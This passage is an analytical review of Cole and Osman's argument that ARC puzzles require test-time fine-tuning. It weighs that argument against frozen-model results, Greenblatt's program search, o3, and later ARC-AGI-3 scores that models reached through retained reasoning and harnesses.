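Cole and Osman start from how deep learning succeeds in other fields. An untrained image classifier can't tell a cat from a dog. An optimiser adjusts its weights over many examples, and the finished network can then classify photographs it wasn't trained on. Cole and Osman call the finished network an artifact. In their view, the abstractions come from the process that made it, which needs both a network and an optimiser.

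Researchers usually test a trained model without updating its weights. That works well when the test resembles the training data, because the weights already contain the right abstractions. A new ARC task may need an abstraction that the weights don't contain, so Cole and Osman continue training the model during the test.

Early results from frozen language models on ARC seemed to support them. In a 2023 study, Mirchandani and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whole tasks as prompts and reported a score of 10.6% on the combined public data. In another study, GPT-4 solved only 23 of 50 tasks, even though the researchers had picked the easiest ones.

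However, Cole and Osman accept that a frozen network can form some new representations. They cite experiments in which BART and T5, two older language models, tracked changing facts in a story, such as whether a container was empty, without any change to their weights. When the experimenters directly altered a model's internal representations of these facts, its continuation of the story changed to match. Cole and Osman conclude that language models may already have the basic capacity for ARC, but that frozen ones struggle to use it well enough.

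This qualifies the central claim. If a frozen network can build some temporary representations, a better one might build all that a task requires, so whether weight updates are necessary depends on how good frozen networks become.

### The claim that ARC is mainly perceptual

Cole and Osman describe ARC tasks as more perceptual than quantitative. Recognising a face is perceptual in this sense because people do it easily but can't list the rules they use. Long multiplication is quantitative because people can follow a written procedure to do it.

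One reason they give is that there are far too many possible rules for a program to search through. Another is that the right way to divide up a grid depends on the task. Touching red and blue squares might form one object in one puzzle and two in another. A program that divides up the grid before comparing the examples may discard information it needs.

They make the same criticism of networks that summarise each demonstration pair separately and then average the summaries. If a rule mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically, averaging could blur its two halves together, and the test input may contain both colours. According to the show's notes, Osman made a related point in his March 2025 podcast interview, arguing that models combining vision and language are poorly suited to ARC because a frozen component fixes how they represent an image before the question has any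 influence.

Cole and Osman also defend direct output, or predicting the answer grid itself. A person can often complete a puzzle faster than they could write a program for it, because the program must spell out every step and work on all the grids. When the team tried generating code, the results were worse than with direct output, though they report no scores. They accept that code has one big advantage. A solver can run a program on the demonstration pairs and reject it if any output is wrong, but it has no correct grid to compare with a direct prediction for the test.

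In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared program synthesis with direct output using TTFT. They trained networks for both approaches on artificial puzzles generated from Python programs. As Cole and Osman summarise the results, program synthesis was better at precise symbolic tasks and direct output was better at perceptual ones, so combining them worked well.

The MIT team's system solved about 36 more of the 400 public evaluation tasks when combined with program synthesis.

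Li's experiment supports TTFT, as Cole and Osman say, but it is also evidence against a strong version of the perceptual claim. If nearly every ARC task were perceptual, adding program synthesis should have helped very little. Osman seems to accept part of this point. According to the notes to his interview, he said that neural networks have basic difficulty with counting and copying, which some ARC tasks require.

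The claim is also hard to test without a definition of "perceptual" that is independent of the results. If researchers call a task perceptual because direct output solves it, they can't use that success as evidence that direct output is good at perception.

### Does training on similar puzzles defeat the purpose?

Chollet designed ARC so that developers couldn't achieve a high score by training a model on similar puzzles, but MindsAI trained its network on a great many ARC-like puzzles. In a 2024 podcast interview, Chollet said that a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be using memorisation, because it would depend on overlap between those puzzles and the test.

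In their own interview that June, Cole, Osman and Hodel discussed whether their method was true to the spirit of Chollet's definition. According to the show's notes, they had some concerns but agreed that the method was promising and could be adapted to similar problems.

Cole and Osman replied more fully in 2025, arguing that pre-training mainly supplies priors, such as a preference for simple rules and a tendency to check a rule against every example, and does more than leak memorised solutions. An untrained network has no built-in information that each input grid is paired with an output grid. Cole and Osman's network has to learn this from data, whereas people who write program-synthesis systems build it in by hand, by directing the search towards programs that fit every pair.

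Their own results support part of this reply. The fully trained base network solved only 5 of the 100 private tasks without test-time techniques. If it had memorised many of the answers, it should have been able to produce them without further training.

But under Chollet's definition, a solver that needs a million practice puzzles has learned less efficiently than one that reaches the same score with a thousand, even if that practice taught it to favor simple rules. Cole and Osman show that the network got something more interesting from its training data than leaked answers, but they don't show that it learned efficiently.

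*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an attempt to use much less data. Its developer trained a small network from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles and altered copies of them, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network learned from the demonstration pairs of all the evaluation tasks together and scored 44% on the public set. Training it on each task separately lowered the score to 20%.

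The fall to 20% supports Cole and Osman's view that a solver needs to learn from other puzzles. But the 44% suggests that a solver can get much of this benefit without a huge collection of artificial puzzles. We can't compare the 44% directly with MindsAI's 39%, because MindsAI's score was on the private tasks, which are harder.

The same developer argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. As evidence, models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared. MindsAI's score also fell, from 55.5% to 12.64%. We would expect these drops if the systems had learned skills specific to the first version, but the newer tasks are also harder, which would lower the score of a solver with general skills too.

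### GPT-4o and the question of what counts as learning

Greenblatt's 2024 entry was an early test of how well a frozen network could perform. He had GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each task and used the demonstration pairs to choose among them. He estimated that this used about 1,000 times as much compute per task as the MindsAI method.

Greenblatt's score of about 50% was on public tasks. MindsAI's system solved 54% of the public evaluation set at the time but only 33% of the private set, according to the notes to the team's June 2024 interview. Greenblatt suggested that the MindsAI method might be more overfitted (too closely adjusted to familiar tasks) than his own. His later scores were almost the same on public and semi-private tasks, which is consistent with that. However, the private and semi-private sets may differ in difficulty, so MindsAI's larger drop isn't clear evidence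 of overfitting.

Critics said that much of the intelligence in the entry came from Greenblatt, who had written long prompts, found a better way to represent the grids and designed the search. He agreed that this work took much of his time, but replied that the method would not work at all with a much weaker model.

The exchange also addressed whether a model with fixed weights can learn, which bears directly on Cole's central claim. One critic argued that it can't, since a new copy would retain nothing from the previous conversation. Greenblatt answered that a system can learn if any part of its state changes in response to its input. In a language model with fixed weights, that part is the activations, the temporary numbers the model calculates while processing its input. He compared them to the passing state of a human brain during the first minute of learning something.

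If Greenblatt is right, TTFT is one of several ways to learn from a task. His program search also used feedback from the demonstration pairs, but to reject programs rather than to change weights.

### o3 and long reasoning

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored far above MindsAI's 55.5%, though on a different hidden set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models had not.

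The training-data objection applies to o3 as well. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training tasks. OpenAI staff added that these made up a tiny part of the training data and that they had done no special work on ARC. ARC Prize could not test a version trained without the ARC puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much they helped.

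The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version and scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored no higher than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at either setting. Long reasoning had not by then made general-purpose models good at every kind of ARC puzzle.

Still, long reasoning can do something very similar to reframing, in which TTFT corrects a model's wrong first reading of a puzzle by changing its weights. A reasoning model can instead write that its first idea fails, then refer back to the grids with that sentence in its input. ARC Prize quotes Claude Opus 4.5 writing that its solution broke one of the puzzle's requirements and that it needed to try other arrangements.

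By the end of 2025, general-purpose models had overtaken the competition systems on ARC-AGI-2, but at a higher price. ARC Prize lists Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task, while NVARC, which trained at test time, won that year's competition with 24.03% for $0.20. Changing the weights at test time was no longer necessary for a high score, though it was still a cheap way to get a fairly good one. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding a loop that checked and improved its answers, but the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per task.

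ARC Prize was more cautious about reasoning, arguing that these models did well only where their training had covered the subject and they could check their answers. On this view, long reasoning doesn't remove the need for the knowledge that Cole and Osman said pre-training provides.

### What retained reasoning adds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clearer test of whether a model needs to change its weights, because researchers have run the same models with different ways of retaining what they learn during a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described such a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves. The other, compaction, condensed long conversations so that the model could continue. With both settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model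 on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The Decoder gives Sol's new score as 38.3%. It also reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3, were available to all users, and had their cost clearly stated.

GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September, did much better. Under the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. A second set-up preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

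| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot when the model had only its notes. But retaining the reasoning helped more, and medium effort was then enough for a nearly perfect score. It also cut the cost of the medium run from about $48,000 to $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

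Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the result to the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The table shows that the harness matters a great deal, but the model matters too, since Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. That score was probably on the easier public games, since OpenAI describes it as a tripling and Sol had earlier scored 13.33% on those games.

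The Sol and Astra results are strong evidence against the idea that a solver must change its weights to handle an unfamiliar task. They fit much better with a broader version of Cole and Osman's claim, that a solver must be able to change in response to the task and keep the changes long enough to use them. TTFT stores the changes in the weights, while Astra could store them in retained reasoning. Training still gave Astra the ability to use that reasoning, and the comparison doesn't show whether further training during a game would have helped.

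Astra's way of playing fits poorly with the perceptual claim. ARC Prize found that it described the games as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track their state and plan moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that similarly requires the model to write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games with their weights unchanged. The team ran Opus first, then Fable on any game where Opus had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

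Zeng and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. The model first has to decide which patterns on the screen are objects and which of their properties matter, then find the rule by which they change. The first part is close to what Cole and Osman mean by perception, and a program with the wrong objects would be of little use. But the second part is program synthesis, which Cole and Osman had considered a poor fit for most ARC tasks.
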